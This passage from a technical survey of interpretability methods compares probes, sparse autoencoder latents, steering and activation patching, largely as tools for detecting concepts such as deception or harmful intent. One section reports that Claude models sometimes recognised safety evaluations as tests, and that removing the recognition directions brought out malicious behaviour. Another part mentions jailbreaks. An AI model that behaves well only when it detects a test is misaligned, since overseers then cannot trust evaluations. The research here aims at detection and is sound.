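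To measure this, they trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. They then built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising words and memorising their tags. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

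| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the larger network could have achieved its score mostly by memorising. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer.

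Two papers criticise this control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context, but its control tag is always the same, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on such a control, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. By that measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other evidence suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain information about a random task. Activations do identify words, and this task requires only a word's identity.

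The inference Barez and colleagues draw from high selectivity, that the activations encode the property, is too strong unless the control covers the shortcut the probe is likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when researchers patch them in. Activations from early positions do so more often than those from late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. For all 50 probes at the main layers, AUC (the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) was higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

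A researcher studying deception could shuffle the labels "lie" and "honest" within each type of instruction. A probe that detects only the instruction would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. Giving every passage its own random label wouldn't help, because nothing in a new passage could predict that label and every control probe would score about 50%.

Even a highly selective probe can detect information the model doesn't use, because training the probe doesn't test whether later layers respond to the direction it finds. A model may carry a detail of the prompt through many layers without that detail affecting the answer.

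### Detecting known concepts

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They used activations from the last token of each text, mainly at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they ranked the latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary by how much their average values differed between positive and negative examples, then trained a logistic regression on the top 16 or 128. They compared this with five ordinary methods trained directly on the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

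When methods are compared on over a hundred tasks, a dictionary probe will score best on some of them by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding dictionary probes to the methods a researcher can choose from improves the results. For each task, they chose the method with the best score on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. With up to 1,024 training examples, they chose a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these probes slightly lowered average test performance. Dictionary probes also didn't help when examples were scarce or one class was rare, and they did no better than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong.

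On eight tasks with shifted test data, dictionary probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, where it did not activate on the phrase. The comparison showed that the latent's label was too broad.

A fair comparison between dictionary probes and baselines gives both the same tokens. Bricken and others had reported a slight advantage for dictionary probes, using each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 tasks, the dictionary probes' win rate over last-token baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use the whole text.

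Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, come closer to testing individual latents. They took 500 concepts from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope latents and had GPT-4o-mini write texts that expressed each one. Every method that needed training had 144 examples per concept. The test set also contained near-misses, which used a related word in a different sense. These are the average AUC scores over two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B:

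| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| Best latent on the training examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts, without activations | 0.914 |
| Latent whose label supplied the concept | 0.695 |

The low score in the last row is largely due to labelling, since choosing a latent by its performance on examples closes most of the gap. Wu and colleagues say that the automatic labels lean towards individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. A classifier that uses only word counts does almost as well as the best latent, so much of the task can be solved from vocabulary. An AUC of 0.917 here is therefore weak evidence that a latent tracks a concept rather than its typical words.

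In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect a harder concept, harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. Their positive examples included requests disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Their negative examples included harmless tasks involving harmful text, such as counting its words. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were absent from the training data.

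Linear probes on the activations were nearly perfect, even on the shifted data. No single latent could fit even the training set. A probe on about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar examples, but was distinctly worse on the shifted ones. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed about half the gap. The comparison was slightly unfair to the dictionaries, because the researchers had used latents to find accidental formatting differences between harmful and harmless examples, and had removed those differences before training the linear probes.

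### What the poor results count against

The DeepMind team concluded that its dictionaries had not found the concepts needed for this task, and lowered the priority of research on dictionaries. Smith and colleagues did not settle on a reason. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many concepts and the dictionary is working as intended. Or the model may have a single concept that the dictionary missed.

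In the online discussion of these results, Samuel Marks objected that even a perfect dictionary might not win this comparison, because the experiment assumes that a classifier generalises better if it depends on only a few sensible concepts, and that assumption could be false. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that a slightly lower score would not have troubled him, but that a large gap implied a failure to find the right concepts. Nanda seems right about single latents, because a latent that can't fit the training set is a poor candidate for "harmful intent" even if the assumption about generalisation is false.

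In all these experiments, the researcher names the concept beforehand. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that dictionaries are more useful when the researcher is trying to find the concept, for example when asking which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it. A probe can't answer that question, because someone must first decide what to label. They also expect dictionaries to do worse than probes at detection, since a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, but they note that results for known concepts have been improving. For steering, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report much better results in *Steering LLMs?* when they use labelled data to select and label the latents.

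This is a good defence of dictionaries as a tool for discovery, but the discoveries still need testing. Once someone has found a latent and labelled it "deception", the concept is known, and a probe can test whether the label is right. The point about lost information also doesn't settle how a latent will compare with a linear probe. An encoder discards information, but it could in principle make what remains easier for a simple classifier to use, which is what Kantamneni and colleagues had hoped to find.

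### Latents and human annotations

Texts that a language model writes to express a concept may contain telltale words. Klotz and colleagues instead used photographs that people had annotated, including bird pictures with 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern. They trained dictionaries on activations from two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and looked for latents that were active on the pictures with each attribute.

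Their procedure builds a small group of latents by picking the one that best matches the attribute, setting aside the pictures it covers, and picking another for the rest. It stops when the group's F1 score no longer improves. Groups of up to three latents consistently did better than single latents, but all the CLIP dictionaries still fell well short of linear probes trained on the same attributes. The comparison may somewhat understate how well the latents perform, because the researchers counted any value above zero as active, whereas training fits a probe's threshold to the labels.

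The best matches could be misleading too. The top four images for the latent matched to "sports ball" were all about tennis, and one contained no visible ball. For "orange upperparts", three of the top four birds were orange underneath. The latents seem to track tennis and orange plumage, which only partly overlap with the annotated concepts.

Klotz and colleagues checked their matches on pairs of images that differed in one attribute. For TopK dictionaries trained on CLIP's activations for the bird pictures, matching improved up to a dictionary size of 2,048 latents, but the response to edited images peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. A latent from a larger dictionary can therefore match the labels better but detect the attribute less well.

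### Different directions for the same concept

A latent and a probe can detect the same concept even if their directions have low cosine similarity, because a good probe direction also depends on how the activation varies for reasons unrelated to the concept.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. Within each class, both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The concept raises the average of the first coordinate by 2 and leaves the second unchanged, so the difference between the class averages is $\mu = (2, 0)$. If both classes are equally common and normally distributed, the most accurate linear probe has the direction

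$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\mu, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w \propto (1, -0.8)$$

The angle between this direction and the difference in averages is $\arctan(0.8)$, or about 39 degrees, and their cosine similarity is 0.78.

The second coordinate contains no information about the concept on its own, but it is strongly correlated with the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.6 and leaves the distance between the averages at 2. Accuracy rises from 84% to 95%, even though both directions detect the same concept.

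The angle can be much larger. If the second coordinate has a fifth of the spread and the correlation stays at 0.8, the best direction becomes $(1, -4)$. This direction is 76 degrees from the difference in averages (cosine similarity 0.24), and its accuracy is still 95%.

A latent has two directions. Its encoder row determines how the latent's value is computed from an activation, so it is comparable to the probe's weights. Its decoder column is what the latent adds to an activation, which makes it comparable to the difference in averages. A researcher who has only the probe can estimate the direction of that difference by multiplying the probe's weights by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. In the first example, this turns $(1, -0.8)$ into $(0.36, 0)$, which points along the difference in averages. The distinction between the two kinds of direction may also help explain why Wu and colleagues'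 linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering.

The outputs of the latent and the probe on new examples are therefore better evidence of whether they agree than the similarity of their directions. In the first example, the readings along the two directions have a correlation of 0.82 when both classes are equally represented. A researcher who finds a low cosine similarity should check this correlation and how much the errors overlap before concluding that the latent and the probe track different things.

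### Why a latent and a probe disagree

When their verdicts do differ, the pattern of errors and a few further tests can help to identify the cause:

| Cause | What one would observe |
|---|---|
| Absorption | The latent is silent on particular words or topics, and a more specific latent is active there |
| The concept is spread over many latents | Each latent has low recall, and adding latents keeps improving the score on new examples |
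| The probe uses a correlated cue | Its false alarms cluster in one near-miss set, and its accuracy falls when the cue no longer accompanies the concept |
| The labels define a different concept from the model's | The latent departs from the labels in a consistent way that someone can describe, and predicts the model's behaviour better than the labels do |
| The reconstruction loses information | A probe trained on the reconstruction does worse than one trained on the original activation |

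The DeepMind team ran the last of these tests. Probes trained on the dictionary's reconstruction were significantly worse on the shifted data than probes trained on the original activations. The dictionary had therefore discarded relevant information that no choice of its latents could have fully recovered.

It is harder to recognise when the model defines a concept differently from the benchmark. A commenter in the discussion with Marks imagined a model with a concept of "schmarmful intent", which has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmark defines it. A probe trained on the benchmark's labels would learn the benchmark's concept, and a latent for the model's own concept would look slightly inaccurate. The commenter suggested testing whether the probe or the latent better predicts the model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses a request. Refusal is an imperfect measure,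 because a jailbroken model may recognise a harmful request and still comply.

Errors in the labels can produce a similar pattern. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but disagreed with many labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels in a sample. On sentences where the vote and the label differed, the latent agreed with the vote more often than a logistic regression probe trained on the original labels did. If the vote was right, the probe had learned some of the labeling mistakes.

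A latent and a probe can also agree because both rely on the same spurious cue. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, one latent identified the ChatGPT texts with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. The logistic regression probe had learned the same cue. Texts with matched endings would have been needed to show whether either method detected anything else.

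Suppose a probe for deception flags 90% of lies and 30% of honest answers that follow an instruction to deceive, while the best latent flags 60% of lies and 2% of those honest answers. The probe's false alarms suggest that it partly detects the instruction. The researcher can add more of those honest answers to the probe's training data as negatives and test it again on new examples. If its false alarms fall to 2% and it now flags only 62% of lies, most of its advantage over the latent came from detecting the instruction. If its false alarms fall to 2% but it still flags 90% of lies, the latent is missing lies that can be detected from the activations, and the researcher should look for absorption, other latents that share the concept, or information lost in the reconstruction.

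## Intervening: steering and causal use

A probe and a latent can agree on every new example even if nothing later in the model depends on the direction they detect. To test for this dependence, researchers change the activation while the model runs and observe the output. These experiments address two separate questions, whether pushing the activation along the direction changes the output and whether the model relies on the direction when processing ordinary inputs. The answers can differ because a strong push may change the output only by creating activations that no ordinary input would produce, and a direction the model does rely on may seem inert if a researcher pushes at the wrong layer or by the wrong amount.

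Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusals to illustrate what decoding and intervention can each show. If activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from them. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the model has a refusal variable, or that it would have refused a particular jailbroken prompt if the activation had been different. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes". They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

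### Steering and its dose

Steering along a direction $d$ changes the activation $h$ at each token of a chosen layer to

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

The number $\alpha$ is the dose. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, work through the dictionary instead. They raise the value of one latent by $s$ times the largest value of any latent at that position, $a_{\max}$, and pass the result through the decoder, so the model continues with

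$$h' = \hat{x} + s\,a_{\max}\,d$$

The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ differs slightly from the original activation, so this procedure changes the model even when $s$ is zero. The unsteered baseline should therefore use $\hat{x}$ rather than the original activation.

In one example, researchers steer a model with a latent associated with hair while it continues the words "She saw a". At low strength, the text is about a woman in black clothes, as it was without steering. At moderate strength, it describes a girl whose hair is a mess, and at high strength it only repeats the word "hair". Someone who tested only one strength could conclude that the latent has no effect, that it works well, or that it breaks the model.

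The geometry helps to explain the damage. If an activation has length 100 and is perpendicular to $d$, adding $10d$ turns it by about 6 degrees, while adding $200d$ turns it by 63 degrees. Later layers have probably never received anything like the second activation in training.

Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept in AxBench. A language model gave every response three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength on five instructions and tested it on five others, because choosing it on the test instructions would have inflated the score. Greater strength always made the model follow instructions less well. At the earlier layers, too much strength also made the concept less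 apparent.

### Random directions of equal length

Adding any large vector to a model's activations disturbs the model, so a steering result needs a comparison with random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and tokens. Suppose a researcher steers with a "deception" latent and with 99 random vectors, and counts false answers. If the latent were no better than a random vector at producing false answers, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of producing more than all 99. If she chose the latent because it steered best out of 50, she should compare it with the best of 50 random vectors.

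Random directions are a lenient comparison because many of them point mostly away from the region where activations normally vary, and later layers may hardly respond to them. Directions of unrelated latents, scaled to the same length, are a stricter one. The predicted effect should also be specific. For example, steering towards deception should make the model state things it would otherwise deny, and an increase in vague or garbled answers would not count.

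### Latents that detect and latents that produce

A latent's label usually describes the text that activates it, which may not predict how the latent affects the output. Arad and colleagues measured both. They multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into next-token scores, and kept the 20 tokens with the highest scores. A latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. To calculate its output score, they used the latent to steer the model strongly after the neutral words "In my experience," and measured how probable the highest-ranked token on the list became.

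Among 100 latents sampled from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers, output scores were high in the last third, and both were low in between. The hair latent had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. A latent for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Strongly steering with this latent made the model mostly repeat "school", with only an occasional "primary".

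Arad and colleagues count this as failed steering, which it is if the goal is to control text. But the result looks more favourable as evidence about what the latent represents. "School" usually follows "primary", so the later layers apparently responded to the latent as though the current word were "primary", as its label would suggest. A latent can therefore have the causal role its label implies even if steering it seldom makes the model output that label.

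When they discarded latents with low output scores, the average number of listed tokens in the steered text rose from between 0.5 and 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Discarding latents at random had no such effect. Some of this gain is built in, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens. AxBench, where a language model judges the responses, is a more independent test. These are its average steering scores as Wu and colleagues first reported them:

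| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and to steer | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| Latent whose label supplied the concept | 0.165 |
| Best latent on the training examples | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |

Choosing the latent that best detects a concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. Arad and colleagues' filter raised the latents' steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The filtered score at layer 31 is higher than the score of any other method that works on activations. However, the comparison favors the latents, because their average covers only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the other methods' averages cover all 500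 concepts.

Later work also suggests that the problem is how latents are selected. Jørgensen and Hansen came close to LoRA's score by choosing and labelling latents in the supervised way mentioned earlier, and found that very sparse dictionaries may not be necessary. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are often not the best for steering it. Latents that resemble a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well, so it may be worth including several fragments of a split concept.

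None of this shows whether the model relies on the latents. Joshi and colleagues describe a successful steering direction as a control handle. Such a direction may combine several concepts, and other directions might work as well.

### Removing a direction

Ablation is the simplest test of reliance. The researcher removes the activation's component along the direction and checks whether the model gets worse at tasks that need the concept:

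$$h' = h - (d \cdot h)\,d$$

This sets the reading along $d$ to zero, which may be an abnormal value. If the readings on ordinary text lie between 4 and 6, setting them to zero pushes the activation far in the negative direction. Replacing each reading with the average, 5, removes the differences between inputs and keeps the activation in its usual range.

As in Harding's test with "is" and "are", a drop in performance is informative only if it is selective. Removing a direction for singular and plural should not affect arithmetic, and removing random directions of similar size should harm verb agreement less. Even then, ablation shows only that the model lost something useful, not that it treated the missing value as singular or plural. To show that, the researcher has to substitute a different value and see whether the output changes to match.

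### Activation patching

In activation patching, the replacement comes from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the procedure with landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and store the activation of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it normally completes with "Rome".
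3. During this second run, replace the component's activation with the stored one.

If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are. However, the stored activation may contain everything the model knows about the Eiffel Tower, including its height and its age. To test a single direction $v$, the researcher replaces only the reading along it. If $p_A$ is the reading in the stored activation and $p_B$ the reading in the current one, then

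$$h_B' = h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

Patching is also called an interchange intervention, especially when it is used to test a hypothesis about a particular concept. It has an advantage over steering: the inserted value comes from a real input, so researchers don't have to choose how strongly to intervene.

Suppose a researcher claims that a direction represents the continent of a city, with a reading of 3 for European cities and −2 for Asian ones. She runs the model on sentences about Paris and replaces the reading with the one from "Tokyo is a large city". This subtracts $5v$ from the activation at the last token of "Paris" and leaves the rest unchanged. Different hypotheses then predict different answers:

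| Sentence about Paris | The direction represents the continent | It represents the whole city | The model doesn't use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in the continent of" | Asia | Asia | Europe |
| "People in Paris speak" | French | Japanese | French |
| "Paris is in the country of" | France | Japan | France |

The answer "Asia" alone would not distinguish the claim about continents from the claim about the whole city. The researcher also needs the other two sentences, and she should repeat the test with many pairs of cities.

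### RAVEL and distributed alignment search

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned this test into a benchmark with five kinds of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. It includes 3,552 cities, for example, each with six attributes, and 150 sentence templates for asking about them. The Cause score is the share of interventions that change the target attribute to the value from the other entity. The Iso score is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged. The overall score is the average of the two.

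They also tested a method that learns the directions from interventions. Distributed alignment search starts with $k$ perpendicular directions of length one, the columns of a matrix $V$. For a base input and a source input, it exchanges the part of the activation that lies along these directions:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + V V^{\mathsf T}\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

The researcher specifies the answer the model should give after the intervention, such as "Asia", and training adjusts $V$ to make that answer more probable while the model's weights stay frozen. A multi-task version also rewards directions that leave the other attributes unchanged.

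The overall scores, in per cent, are for Llama 2 7B at the best layer for each method:

| Method | New entities | New sentence templates |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task version | 60.1 | 65.6 |

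An intervention that changed nothing would score about 50, as on the causal editing test described earlier, so the dictionary and the probe did no better than leaving the model alone. The dictionary was trained on only 100,000 sentences for each kind of entity, which is little data by current standards, so its low score is weak evidence about larger dictionaries. High scores also call for caution, because random dictionaries were competitive with trained ones on the earlier test.

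Some attributes were hard to separate by any method. Directions that ordinary alignment search found for the continent also changed the time zone in 62% of cases. The multi-task version mostly fixed this, but neither version could isolate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. This may not be a defect in the methods, since changing Paris's country to Japan could reasonably change its language to Japanese too. Whether the change of language counts as a failure depends on whether the claim is about the country alone or also about what follows from it.

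### Directions that work through a dormant pathway

Alignment search looks for directions that change the output, but Makelov and colleagues showed that it can find one the model doesn't use. This happens when a direction combines two others, called disconnected and dormant. Activation along the disconnected direction differs between the two inputs but doesn't affect later computation. Activation along the dormant direction could change the output but is the same for both inputs.

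In a two-dimensional example, let the first coordinate be disconnected and the second dormant. Input A has the activation $(1, 0)$ and input B has $(-1, 0)$. Now patch from A into B along the diagonal direction $v = (0.71, 0.71)$. The readings along $v$ are 0.71 and −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41 times $v$, which is $(1, 1)$:

| What the patch replaces | Activation of B after the patch | Effect on the output |
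|---|---|---|
| The disconnected coordinate | $(1, 0)$ | None |
| The dormant coordinate | $(-1, 0)$ | None |
| Both coordinates | $(1, 0)$ | None |
| The diagonal direction | $(0, 1)$ | The output changes |

The diagonal direction passes a simple test of causal use, since the activation along it differs between the two inputs and patching it changes the answer. But neither input activates the coordinate that produces the effect, so the patch has created a pathway from the concept to the output that the model didn't have.

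Feedforward layers can easily contain directions that only seem to encode a concept. In the smallest version of GPT-2, each feedforward layer turns 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden values can't affect the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used alignment search on a task where the model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. In a feedforward layer that contributes almost nothing to the task, they found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names. They expect such directions in every feedforward layer that lies between two components that pass a concept along.

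Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, and show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition. They attribute the cases that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated the directions.

This is a serious objection to using the definition as a filter, but what the two-dimensional example demonstrates can still happen, so a successful patch along a learned direction needs further checks. One check is to patch the whole component. If that has no effect but patching a single direction inside it does, the direction may work through a dormant pathway, or the patch may have separated two effects that normally cancel out. Another check is to split the direction into the part that later layers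 can respond to and the part they can't, then test whether the first part varies with the concept on ordinary inputs.

Makelov and colleagues don't reject patching altogether. In the same task, they found a direction in the residual stream that does carry the order of the names, and confirmed its role with separate experiments on the components that write to it and respond to it. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem than the inside of a feedforward layer.

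### Maps that fit any algorithm

Researchers often use interchange interventions to test whether a model follows an algorithm with named intermediate steps. They look for a function, called an alignment map, that translates activations into the values of those steps, then check whether exchanging a value changes the output as the algorithm predicts. In distributed alignment search, the map is a rotation, which is linear.

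*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, such a map exists between any network and any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. The activation then identifies the input, so a sufficiently flexible map can compute the algorithm itself and select an activation that leads to the required answer. This resembles the problem with flexible probes, which can learn a task that the model doesn't perform.

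In experiments on language models with random weights, interventions using flexible maps agreed 100% of the time with the algorithm for identifying who receives something. These interventions also worked in the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. A perfect score with such a map therefore isn't evidence that the model follows the algorithm.

According to Sutter and colleagues, the problem doesn't arise if the map has to be linear, so it doesn't count against tests of a single direction. But requiring a linear map assumes something about how models store information that may be false for some concepts. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They did find that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training progressed, which suggests a partial solution. A researcher can compare a trained model with a random one using maps of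 the same complexity, and treat only the difference as evidence.

### Backup pathways

The opposite mistake is to see that removing a component does little harm and conclude that the model doesn't use it. Makelov and colleagues cite work by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, who found that later components can compensate when an earlier one stops working. Suppose a component normally adds 4 to the correct answer's score, and a backup adds 3 only when the first one fails. Removing the first component lowers the score by only 1, even though it normally supplies all 4 points.

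To measure a component's full contribution, a researcher can ablate it while holding later components at their values from the unmodified run, so that the backup can't compensate. She can also ablate the component and its suspected backup together.

Patching in both directions helps show whether either of two components is enough for a correct answer or the model needs both. A researcher can replace a component's activation in a run where the model answers correctly with one from a run where it doesn't, or restore the correct activation in the failed run. If either component is enough, replacing one activation in the correct run changes nothing, but restoring one in the failed run corrects the answer. If the model needs both, replacing one makes the answer wrong, and restoring one doesn't correct it. Joshi and colleagues recommend both tests because a component can be sufficient for an effect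 without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient.

### Concepts traced through a large model

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic made the most extensive recent attempt to trace named concepts into later computation, studying Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They calculated a direction for each token in the vocabulary rather than using a dictionary. Averaged over a thousand prompts, each direction makes the model more likely to produce its token, immediately or later. The direction's label comes from this average effect on the output, so nobody has to interpret top-activating passages.

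One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers "8", and the "spider" direction is active in the middle layers although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation and left everything else unchanged, the answer changed to "6". Across 50 such prompts, with a randomly chosen replacement from the same category, the swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of cases in Haiku 4.5 and in 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

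Exchanging the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the numbers, which fits a model that first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction contains some of the "8" direction, in which case exchanging the animals would change the answer without any reasoning about animals.

The directions had been selected for their influence on output, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested a representation that hadn't. They averaged activations over prompts that imply the same intermediate concept in different ways, and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then split the resulting direction into a part made up of at most 25 token directions and a remainder, and exchanged each part separately on 90 prompts:

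| Part exchanged | Share of its variance | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| The part made of token directions | roughly 10–15% | 61% |
| The remainder | the rest | 28% |
| The remainder, with the token directions held at their original values | the rest | 6% |

In the last row, holding the token directions fixed removed most of the remainder's effect, so the remainder had worked largely by changing them at later layers. The size of a representation is therefore a poor guide to its importance, since the remainder held most of the variance but had little effect of its own.

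In another experiment, the researchers gave the model eight passages whose language was evident but never named. For a Spanish passage, they swapped the model's "Spanish" and "French" directions. The model's answer changed to French when it was asked to name the language, and from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The word "Spanish" was about equally detectable in all these tasks, so a probe would have found the same information each time, although the model depended on that direction for only some of them.

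Removing the ten most active token directions at each position gave similar results. The heaviest form of removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. In a separate experiment on how the models describe their experiences, removal made the language much more detached, while disturbances of equal size had little effect.

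These results are good evidence that the models use some labelled directions in reasoning. They don't show that the directions include every concept involved. The method covers only concepts expressed as single tokens, and exchanges often failed for number words, perhaps because the model's working representation of a number doesn't align with the direction for the word. The exchanges were also made at every token and over a range of layers, so they don't identify which later components respond to the change.

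The work includes a case close to deception. During safety evaluations, directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" were sometimes active, which suggests that the model had recognised the test. Removing these directions could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. This change is evidence that the model was acting on the information, whereas the words alone would only have shown that the information was present.

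### Evidence of use in ordinary operation

Suppose a model's instructions include a password and an order to deny knowing it. A researcher believes a "deception" latent helps produce the denial. She can collect two more runs with the same password, one in which the model may reveal it and one in which it must decline openly, for example by saying the password is confidential.

She first checks that the latent's value differs between the unmodified runs, because a direction that never varies can't carry the information. She then takes its value from each of the other runs and puts it into the run with the denial:

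| Source of the new value | If the latent represents lying | If it represents secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| The run that reveals the password | No false denial | The model gives the password |
| The run that declines openly | An open refusal | The false denial remains |

The password should stay the same throughout. If the model gives a wrong password or writes nonsense, the exchange has disturbed something else. If the latent is sufficient for the decision, the model should lie after the reverse exchange, from the denial into the open refusal. If the reverse exchange has no effect, the latent may still be one of several things the model needs in order to lie.

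The evidence that the model ordinarily uses the latent would be strong if the exchanges worked in situations not used to choose the latent, if random directions and unrelated latents did not have the same effect, and if the latent's normal values were enough. The researcher should also remove the latent and hold later components fixed to check whether they compensate for its loss. Finally, she can look for components that respond to the latent. If holding their outputs at the original values stops the exchange from working, she has found part of the route from the latent to the lie. The claim would still cover only lies of this kind, since the model might produce other lies without the latent, just as it continued a Spanish passage without relying on the direction for "Spanish".

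## Testing across languages and between text and images

Patching English prompts can show that a model uses a latent, but the latent might represent a handful of English words rather than a concept. Testing it on other languages and on images helps distinguish these possibilities. If the latent is active on an English sentence about a bridge, on the sentence's Chinese translation and on a photograph of the bridge, it isn't responding to a particular word or spelling, because the three inputs share none.

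In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. They had trained the dictionary on text alone, so the link between words and pictures must have come from the model.

Translation changes the words of a text but keeps its meaning, so it doesn't rule out related concepts that a latent might represent instead. For example, a latent for stories about liars would also be active on such stories in Chinese. Of the three readings of a "deception" latent described earlier, translation mainly tests the first, that the latent tracks the vocabulary of deceit, and it tests that reading well. The single-token latents that dictionaries find in random models should fail this test, since a sentence and its translation usually share few tokens.

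### Comparing texts with the same meaning

The simplest experiment gives a model the same content in several forms and counts the latents that the forms share. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian uses both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss, so a researcher can change only the script. Karne paired each sentence with a paraphrase, which native speakers checked, and with an unrelated sentence of similar length.

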